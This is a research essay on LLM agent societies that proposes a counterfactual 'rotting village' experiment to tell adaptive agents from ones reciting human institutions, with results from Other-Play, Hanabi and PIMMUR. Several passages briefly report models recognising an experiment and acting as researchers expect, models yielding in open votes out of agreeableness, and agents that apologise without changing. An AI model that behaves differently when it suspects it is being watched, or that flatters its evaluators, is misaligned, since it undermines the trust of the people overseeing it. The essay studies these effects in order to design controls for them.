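Some conventions that learning agents settle on are arbitrary. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two players who can't communicate each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained together agree on one of the nine and score 1. But another pair will probably agree on a different one, so agents from separate pairs match only about one time in nine and average 0.11. Agents from separate pairs would do much better if they pulled the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they can tell apart from the rest.

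The Other-Play training method leads agents to this lever. It shuffles the labels of equivalent options differently for each partner, so a convention like "pull the third lever" stops working.

Hu and colleagues also tested Other-Play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and give each other hints. The maximum score is 25. Agents with ordinary training scored 23.97 with the partner they had trained with but averaged 2.52 with separately trained ones. In one mismatched pair, an agent gave a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its partner read it as "play your second card". Other-Play, which shuffled the colours, raised the average with separately trained partners to 15.32 and barely changed the score with familiar partners.

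Training several groups can therefore help researchers separate the two kinds of convention. If all the groups store food in more than one chest, the world probably rewards it. If some use the two chests on the left and others the two on the right, the choice of side is arbitrary, and language model agents shouldn't lose marks for choosing differently.

Agreement between groups can also come from the way researchers trained them. One of the ordinary Hanabi agents scored 20.99 with partners whose training differed only in its random starting point, but 9.15 with people. People averaged 15.75 with an Other-Play agent, so human mistakes explain only part of the low score. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) examines how well methods like Other-Play work when implementations differ. To learn which conventions a world rewards, researchers should vary the learning algorithm and the network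 as well as the random starting point.

Language model agents have an advantage in such games because their training text gives them shared expectations. If the levers were numbered, many agents might choose the first without discussing it. Human habits like this can be useful when agents only need to make the same choice.

### Building houses with both kinds of agent

*Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (Dizaji, 2024) compares the two kinds of agent most directly. Dizaji built similar worlds for reinforcement learners in the AI Economist and for language model agents in Concordia.

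Both worlds have six agents, who gather and trade wood, stone and iron and can build three types of house. Three are experts, and the other three are novices with little building skill. In the reinforcement learning version, novices must buy enough skill from the experts before they can build. Agents earn income by building houses, trading houses or trading skill, and only building requires labour.

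Each world also has a planner that sets taxes, which pay for more wood, stone or iron. In Concordia, the game master does this job. Dizaji compared three governments that differ in who decides which materials to fund:

- **Full-Libertarian:** each agent decides how to invest its own taxes.
- **Semi-Libertarian/Utilitarian:** the agents vote by ranking the materials, and the planner follows the result.
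- **Full-Utilitarian:** the planner decides alone.

Dizaji wanted to know which government gives agents the strongest incentive to build houses themselves. The two kinds of agent gave different answers.

| Agents | Planner's goal | What Dizaji compared | Highest when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learners | Average of two goals | Houses built relative to houses traded and to skill traded | Agents vote |
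| Language model agents | Equality | Houses built, skill traded | The planner decides |
| Language model agents | Productivity | Houses built, houses traded, skill traded | Each agent decides |

Voting came first among the reinforcement learners but in neither case among the language model agents. The experiment can't show whether this is because language models were trained on so much text about governments. The learners' results are ratios and the language model agents' are amounts, so a government could come first on one measure and not on the other. Even among the learners, the ranking depended on the measure, since productivity and equality were both highest when the planner decided alone.

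The two worlds also differed in more than their agents. In one, code calculated the results and a trained planner set the taxes. In the other, a language model did both jobs, and its output could have reflected expectations about governments. Dizaji ran each setting only once and describes some of the differences between governments in Concordia as slight. Dizaji also says that the reinforcement learners trained for too few time steps (5,000) to be sure they had settled on a final strategy, although their rewards levelled off smoothly in almost every run.

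A better comparison would run both kinds of agent many times in the same coded world, with the same planner and measures. It would also need a government that harms the agents and they can replace. Dizaji's agents could vote on materials but not on how they were governed.

### Learners as a reference for language model agents

To use reinforcement learners as a reference in the rotting village, researchers would train several populations there and several more in the ordinary village. The learners would have the same actions as the language model agents, except for speech. To give them the same goal as well, each learner's reward should be the total food the village eats. If learners were rewarded only for what they ate themselves, they might keep raiding the chests until everybody stored one unit in a bag and shared nothing. That outcome would reflect the designer's choice of reward more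 than the way food rots.

Researchers would then record how each population stores its food, using a measure that ignores arbitrary choices such as which chest is which. The amount in the fullest chest would work well. The village has 20 spare units each summer, and the villagers' bags can hold ten of them. For no food to rot in the rotting village, the fullest of the four chests must hold between 3 and 10 units, while in the ordinary village it can hold from 3 to 20.

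If the trained populations end up spread across these ranges, a language model group that puts all 20 units in one chest would be within the learners' range in the ordinary village but 10 units above it in the rotting one. The comparison would therefore penalise the group only for keeping a village store where food rots. Researchers should also compare how much food the two kinds of agent eat, because a group could store its food differently from the learners and do just as well.

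The learners would be a good reference only if they ate about as much as the best scripted villagers, who eat 400 units in ten years. If the learners eat much less, they haven't found the best arrangement, and a language model group that differs from them may be doing better.

This is likely to happen with anything complicated, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that an agent has already tried. Agents in Fruit Market choose from 28 actions. If a useful routine takes ten particular actions in a row, an agent acting at random has about a 1 in 300 trillion chance of producing it on a given attempt. The 16 agents in a Fruit Market population together took only about 13 billion actions in training. Rewards for partial progress make the search easier, but a court needs several agents to accuse, judge and punish in the right order, and most of these steps bring no reward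 until the others are in place. Learners are therefore a better reference for storing food or closing a fishery than for a legal system.

Learners also need far more experience than ten winters, so they can show where a village might end up but not how quickly language model agents should get there. They could still help show whether slow change comes from human writing or from habit in general. Researchers could train learners in the ordinary village until they rely on a single chest, move them to the rotting village, and measure how much longer they take to adapt than learners without that experience. Johanson and colleagues trained a new population for every set of conditions and left such changes to future work. DreamerV3 did poorly in Mars after training only in ordinary Crafter, which suggests that the delay could be long. If it is, language model agents that are slow to give up their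 store may have a problem that any agent would have after years of success with one chest.

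## What would a result in an unfamiliar world prove?

Suppose agents keep holding elections in a world where elections harm the group. They may be copying the societies described in their training text, or they may be responding to their situation and making a mistake. How strongly the elections support either explanation depends on how likely they were under each.

### The weight of one election

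Agents are "adaptive" if they work out what their situation requires and "reciting" if they repeat their training text. If both kinds have an 80% chance of holding an election in a human-like world, seeing an election there should not change a researcher's estimate of which kind the agents are.

Now suppose that in a counterfactual world adaptive agents hold an election 20% of the time, perhaps because they haven't noticed the harm yet, while reciting agents still hold one 80% of the time. An election is four times as likely if the agents are reciting (0.8 ÷ 0.2). If we start from even odds, seeing an election raises the probability that they are reciting to 80%, and seeing none lowers it to 20%.

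This calculation is only as reliable as the percentages in it. If adaptive agents plan badly and hold harmful elections half of the time, an election favours recital by only 1.6 to one (0.8 ÷ 0.5).

The calculation should also include the human-like control, because agents that rarely hold elections in any world would look adaptive if tested only in the counterfactual one. The last column below gives the chance that agents hold an election in the human-like world and none in the counterfactual one.

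| Agents | Election in human-like world | Election in counterfactual world | Election in human-like world only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 80% | 20% | 64% |
| Reciting | 80% | 80% | 16% |
| Averse to elections | 20% | 20% | 16% |

Together, the two worlds can favour adaptation by four to one over both rivals.

### Ten runs of one model

Ten villages running on the same model share their weights, prompt and world, so their results are not independent. A single word in the prompt, such as "council", might make this model hold elections every time, even if it usually adapts. If all ten villages held a harmful election, counting each as separate evidence would put the odds for recital at 4¹⁰, or about a million to one, which would overstate them.

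Suppose there is a 50% chance that some quirk like this makes all ten runs turn out the same way, and that the runs are otherwise independent. The probability that all ten runs produce elections is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 45%, if the agents are reciting, and about 10% if they are adaptive. The odds that the agents are reciting are about 4.5 to one, only slightly higher than after a single run.

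Repeated runs show how often this model holds elections with this prompt. According to *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), repeated replies may be independent draws from one model, but anyone who counts them as separate participants will be too confident. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, recommends deciding in advance what counts as an independent unit. In a comparison of models, each model is one unit, however many times it is run.

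As with juries, using different models doesn't make the evidence fully independent. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 models from three companies for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the 750 replies compared time to a river. On one dataset in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, and more accurate models made more similar errors.

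Claims that models are alike need a baseline, though. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports average similarities of 71% to 82% between different models' answers to open-ended questions. But Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs that expressed different ideas still scored above 0.8 for similarity because they answered the same prompt. Two models' constitutions could look alike for the same reason.

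Large groups can also make a slight preference look like a firm one. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) describes a follow-up to the naming game, in which agents score by choosing the same word. As the population grew, small individual preferences added up until every population that reached agreement chose the same word. For some models and words this took only a few agents, and for others about ten thousand.

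### Four outcomes and their controls

A human template can meet four fates in a counterfactual world, and each has more than one explanation.

| Outcome | Explanations to separate | Most useful control |
|---|---|---|
| The template persists | Recital, habit, or a group that can't agree on a change | A single agent that chooses the rule |
| The template disappears | Adaptation, or a dislike of the template everywhere | A matched human-like world |
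| The name stays but the function changes | A new institution under an old label, or new words with no effect | Neutral names for roles and actions |
| Another human form replaces the template | A choice based on results, or a lucky second script | A world that changes halfway |

In the lake world, fish pass through for one round each season, and a vote uses up that round. If agents vote every season and catch nothing, researchers can give a single agent the same information and ask it for the best rule. If it recommends a standing rule instead of a vote, the group's problem lies in persuasion or coordination. If it also recommends voting, the individual agent already has the problem. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), the original naming-game experiment, used a similar baseline by recording which names agents chose before they had any memory of the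 game.

Researchers need to check separately for habit. *Integrating LLM in Agent-Based Social Simulation* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that language models share the human bias towards the status quo. An agent with this bias would keep an inherited election, but it would keep any other inherited rule too. Researchers can therefore test for habit by letting some groups inherit an unfamiliar rule that has also stopped working.

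If the elections stop, the matched world for comparison is the same lake with votes that cost no fishing time.

Agents may also keep an institution's name but change what it does. They might still announce an "election" but draw lots for the winner before the fish arrive. This would be a real improvement, but a researcher who searched the transcripts for the word "election" would miss it. Conversely, Anagnou and Salge warn that agents may apologise and promise to change without acting differently.

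Neutral names help because they give agents no familiar label to keep. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) cites research in which the story around a game changed a model's strategy even though the payoffs stayed the same. If agents stop using an institution sooner when it is called "procedure A" instead of "election", the word "election" was part of what kept it going.

Renaming alone rarely hides a familiar structure. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, Rada and Lisý (2026) disguised tic-tac-toe in several ways. When they changed only the markers and left out the game's name, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite still named the game in 99.8% of its reasoning summaries. When they turned it into a contest to collect three numbers that add up to 30, the model named tic-tac-toe in only 25.6% of summaries but still chose an optimal move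 99.1% of the time. It could therefore play well without saying what the game was, although it may have recognised it silently. GPT-5 nano chose an optimal move 78.5% of the time in the number version, compared with 88.0% in ordinary tic-tac-toe.

Finally, the agents might replace elections with a council of elders. A council that can meet after the fish have gone is a good solution, but the agents may have picked it only because it was the next form of government that came to mind. To test this, researchers can change the world halfway through the experiment so that councils fail too. Agents that judge institutions by their results should then replace the council. Agents that try familiar forms one after another until one works would also pass this test, and they should, because they are responding to the situation.

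### When agents recognise the experiment

Agents might also drop an election because they have guessed that this is what the researchers want to see. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) examines this problem in 576 simulation studies from 350 papers. PIMMUR stands for six conditions on studies that use language model agents to learn about people:

- **Profile:** agents differ from each other.
- **Interaction:** agents respond to what other agents do, not to figures the researcher made up.
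- **Memory:** agents remember earlier events.
- **Minimal control:** the prompt does not push agents towards the expected result.
- **Unawareness:** agents can't tell what the experiment is about.
- **Realism:** researchers compare the results with data on real people.

At least 91.1% of the papers broke one of these conditions, and only 14 studies met all six. Given each study's instructions, six recent models identified the experiment in 65.2% of cases, compared with 50.8% in a pilot with older models and fewer papers. For games about public goods and common-pool resources, the figure was about 91%. Open-ended agent societies were much harder to identify, and only about one in eight was identified by at least half of the models. The models also classified 50.6% of the prompts as steering agents towards the result.

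Four of five published findings weakened when researchers reran the experiments under stricter conditions. In a simulation of fake news, the original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to believe what fits one's existing views. Without that instruction, the share of agents who believed the news fell from 56.1% to 32.8%. In a rumour chain, messages changed faster without the instruction to pass them on accurately. Agents also followed the majority less when they learned others' opinions from a discussion instead of a count.

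The fourth finding concerned balance theory, which predicts, for example, that two people with a common enemy become friends. When agents could read who liked whom, 60.7% of groups of three were balanced, and some agents cited the theory in their reasoning. When they had to infer these relationships from conversation, the share fell to 34.4%. That change made it harder to recognize that the theory applied, but it also made the task harder, so some agents may have misjudged who their friends were.

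The fifth finding, about how social networks grow, was closer to data on real people under the stricter conditions, so enforcing those conditions doesn't always make an effect disappear.

*The PIMMUR Principles* exempts studies of how a group of machines behaves. The test proposed here is one of these and needs no human data, but it could still be spoiled if the models recognise the scenario or are steered towards a result. Flint Ashery and colleagues point out, however, that a model may recognise a game and still follow the prompt literally, without adding anything from memory.

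### Objections to the test

An answer that fits the unfamiliar world may also come from memory. Training text includes anthropology, game theory and science fiction, which describe societies that draw lots, close their fisheries or live without money. Searching the training text for exact matches would miss many of these descriptions. *Soft contamination*, an analysis of the text used to train the Olmo 3 model, found equivalents of 76% of the problems in one programming test and all of those in another.

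*Position* (2023) sets a conclusive standard for emergence: nothing in the training data could have supplied the property. No test of institutions is likely to meet this standard, but it doesn't have to. Researchers can build two worlds that begin with the same prompt but need opposite rules. Agents may remember both rules from training, but they can tell which one to use only from evidence in the world.

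Another suggestion, from *The PIMMUR Principles*, is to use models trained only on historical text, such as Talkie-13B, because that text should contain nothing about experiments devised later. It would still describe elections and granaries, so this approach does more to keep models from recognizing the experiment than to keep them from reusing human templates.

Starting from a familiar form can also be sensible when evidence is thin. Suppose a villager is 90% sure that food keeps in a full chest, and that thieves would empty such a chest in 5% of winters. After finding one filled chest empty, the villager should put the chance that food rots in full chests at 69%, since 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.69. After two, the villager should be 98% sure that it rots. Even a villager who began 99% sure that food keeps should be 80% sure that it rots after two empty chests. Filling one chest in the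 first summer is therefore reasonable, but this reasoning doesn't justify doing so for ten years, so how quickly agents revise their choice is better evidence about them than the first choice itself.

Some institutions may recur because they solve general problems. Anagnou and Salge give the example of sharecropping, in which a labourer pays a landowner with part of the harvest. Sharing the crop spreads the risk of a bad year, which helps explain why such contracts are common. In a survey of more than 300 Indian villages, almost everyone within a village used the same terms, but the terms differed between villages with similar soil and rainfall. This suggests that local convention sets the shares.

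Agents that invent sharecropping in a world with uncertain harvests may be neither reciting nor showing much originality. A counterfactual world has to remove the problem the institution solves, for example by making every harvest certain. If tests with scripted agents show that the institution still fits, agents are right to keep it and the researchers need a different world.

Agents may fail because they plan badly. Rada and Lisý tested three models they classed as frontier models, each in ten games of Connect Four against a search program. The models lost every game, typically within about ten of their own moves, although they beat a random player every time. Knowing a game is evidently not enough to play it well, so a group that fails even when it knows the hidden rule may be unable to carry out the better arrangement.

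Agents may also go along with a bad rule because developers train them to be agreeable. Anagnou and Salge cite an experiment in which models voted in a simulated meeting after their colleagues had argued for the other side. Most of the six models gave way more readily when the colleagues could react to their vote, for instance because the ballots carried names. If agents repeal a harmful rule by secret ballot but keep it in open votes, agreeableness is a better explanation than attachment to the rule. Researchers can also compare a model with the version from before it was trained as an assistant, if the developer has released that version.

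### One experiment in full

The rotting village can separate several of these explanations if it has a mirror image, where the ten-unit limit works in reverse: a chest with ten units or fewer is empty by morning. With the usual 20 spare units each summer, the whole village would eat the following amounts over ten years:

| Arrangement | Ordinary village | Rotting village | Mirror village |
|---|---|---|---|
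| All spare food in one chest | 400 | 200 | 400 |
| Spare food split equally between two chests | 400 | 400 | 200 |

Each group takes over an ordinary village and receives a record of its last ten years, during which scripted villagers used one of these arrangements and lost nothing. The village then either stays ordinary or changes, and the agents have to discover any change for themselves. The prompt is the same in every village apart from the record, and the agents can only gather, eat, store food, take it out of storage and speak.

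The researchers first run two pilots. In the first, groups start in an ordinary village without a record. If most of them don't put their food in one chest, a single store is not these models' template, and the researchers should choose another template. In the second, other groups learn the hidden rules of the rotting and mirror villages. If these groups can't save their food, the task is too hard.

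A group switches when the amount in its fullest chest crosses the ten-unit line and stays on the other side for two years. The table lists predictions of how many groups will switch within five years. The percentages are examples. Researchers should adjust them after the pilots and publish them before the main runs.

| Explanation | One chest, no change | One chest, then rotting | Two chests, no change | Two chests, then mirror |
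|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents adapt | 10% | 80% | 10% | 80% |
| Agents recite | 10% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Agents keep what they inherit | 10% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Agents change things at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Reciting agents should be slow to leave a single store when it fails, but quick to return to a single store when two chests fail. Half of them might combine the two chests even when that arrangement works well. Agents that keep what they inherit should be slow to leave either arrangement.

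Two differences summarise the result. The response to failure is the second column of percentages minus the first, which is 70 points for adaptive agents and 10 for reciting agents. The pull of the template is the fourth column minus the second, which is 60 points for reciting agents and zero under every other explanation.

Experiments with groups alone can't measure this pull fairly, because moving to one chest is easier than moving to two. In the mirror village, one villager can bring a chest to 11 units and save its contents by moving a single unit. In the rotting village, ten units have to leave the full chest before anything in it keeps. The researchers should therefore repeat every condition with a single agent that decides where all the food goes, and measure the pull there. Some bias would remain, because the idea that crowded food can spoil is more familiar to people than the idea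 that food spoils when too little is stored together. This familiarity might help agents leave the single store, so the experiment could understate the pull.

The experiment uses six models from different developers, five versions of the prompt and four histories. Running each combination twice gives 240 groups, and there are another 240 runs with single agents. Two of the five prompts use neutral words for the village and its chests. The researchers average the results for each model, which leaves six figures for each difference. If there were no real pull and the models were independent, all six figures would show a pull by chance in one of every 64 experiments. The true chance is probably higher because the models share much of their training text, so the researchers should also report each model separately.

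Researchers should put any questions during a run to copies of the villagers, as in the comprehension check, because answering questions can change what agents do. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) privately asked agents what others usually contribute to a shared fund and what people ought to contribute, and included the answers in later prompts. Contributions rose by 0.58 to 1.39 units out of ten in the four small models tested. Researchers should also ask the copies what they think the experiment is about, to check whether agents that guess correctly behave differently.

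The result may well fall between the predictions. If 55% of single agents leave one failing chest and 80% leave two failing chests, the 25-point difference is the pull of the template. If only 10% switch when nothing changes, the response to failure is 45 points, the difference between 55% and 10%. These agents would be learning from their losses, but more slowly when the losses came from a familiar institution.
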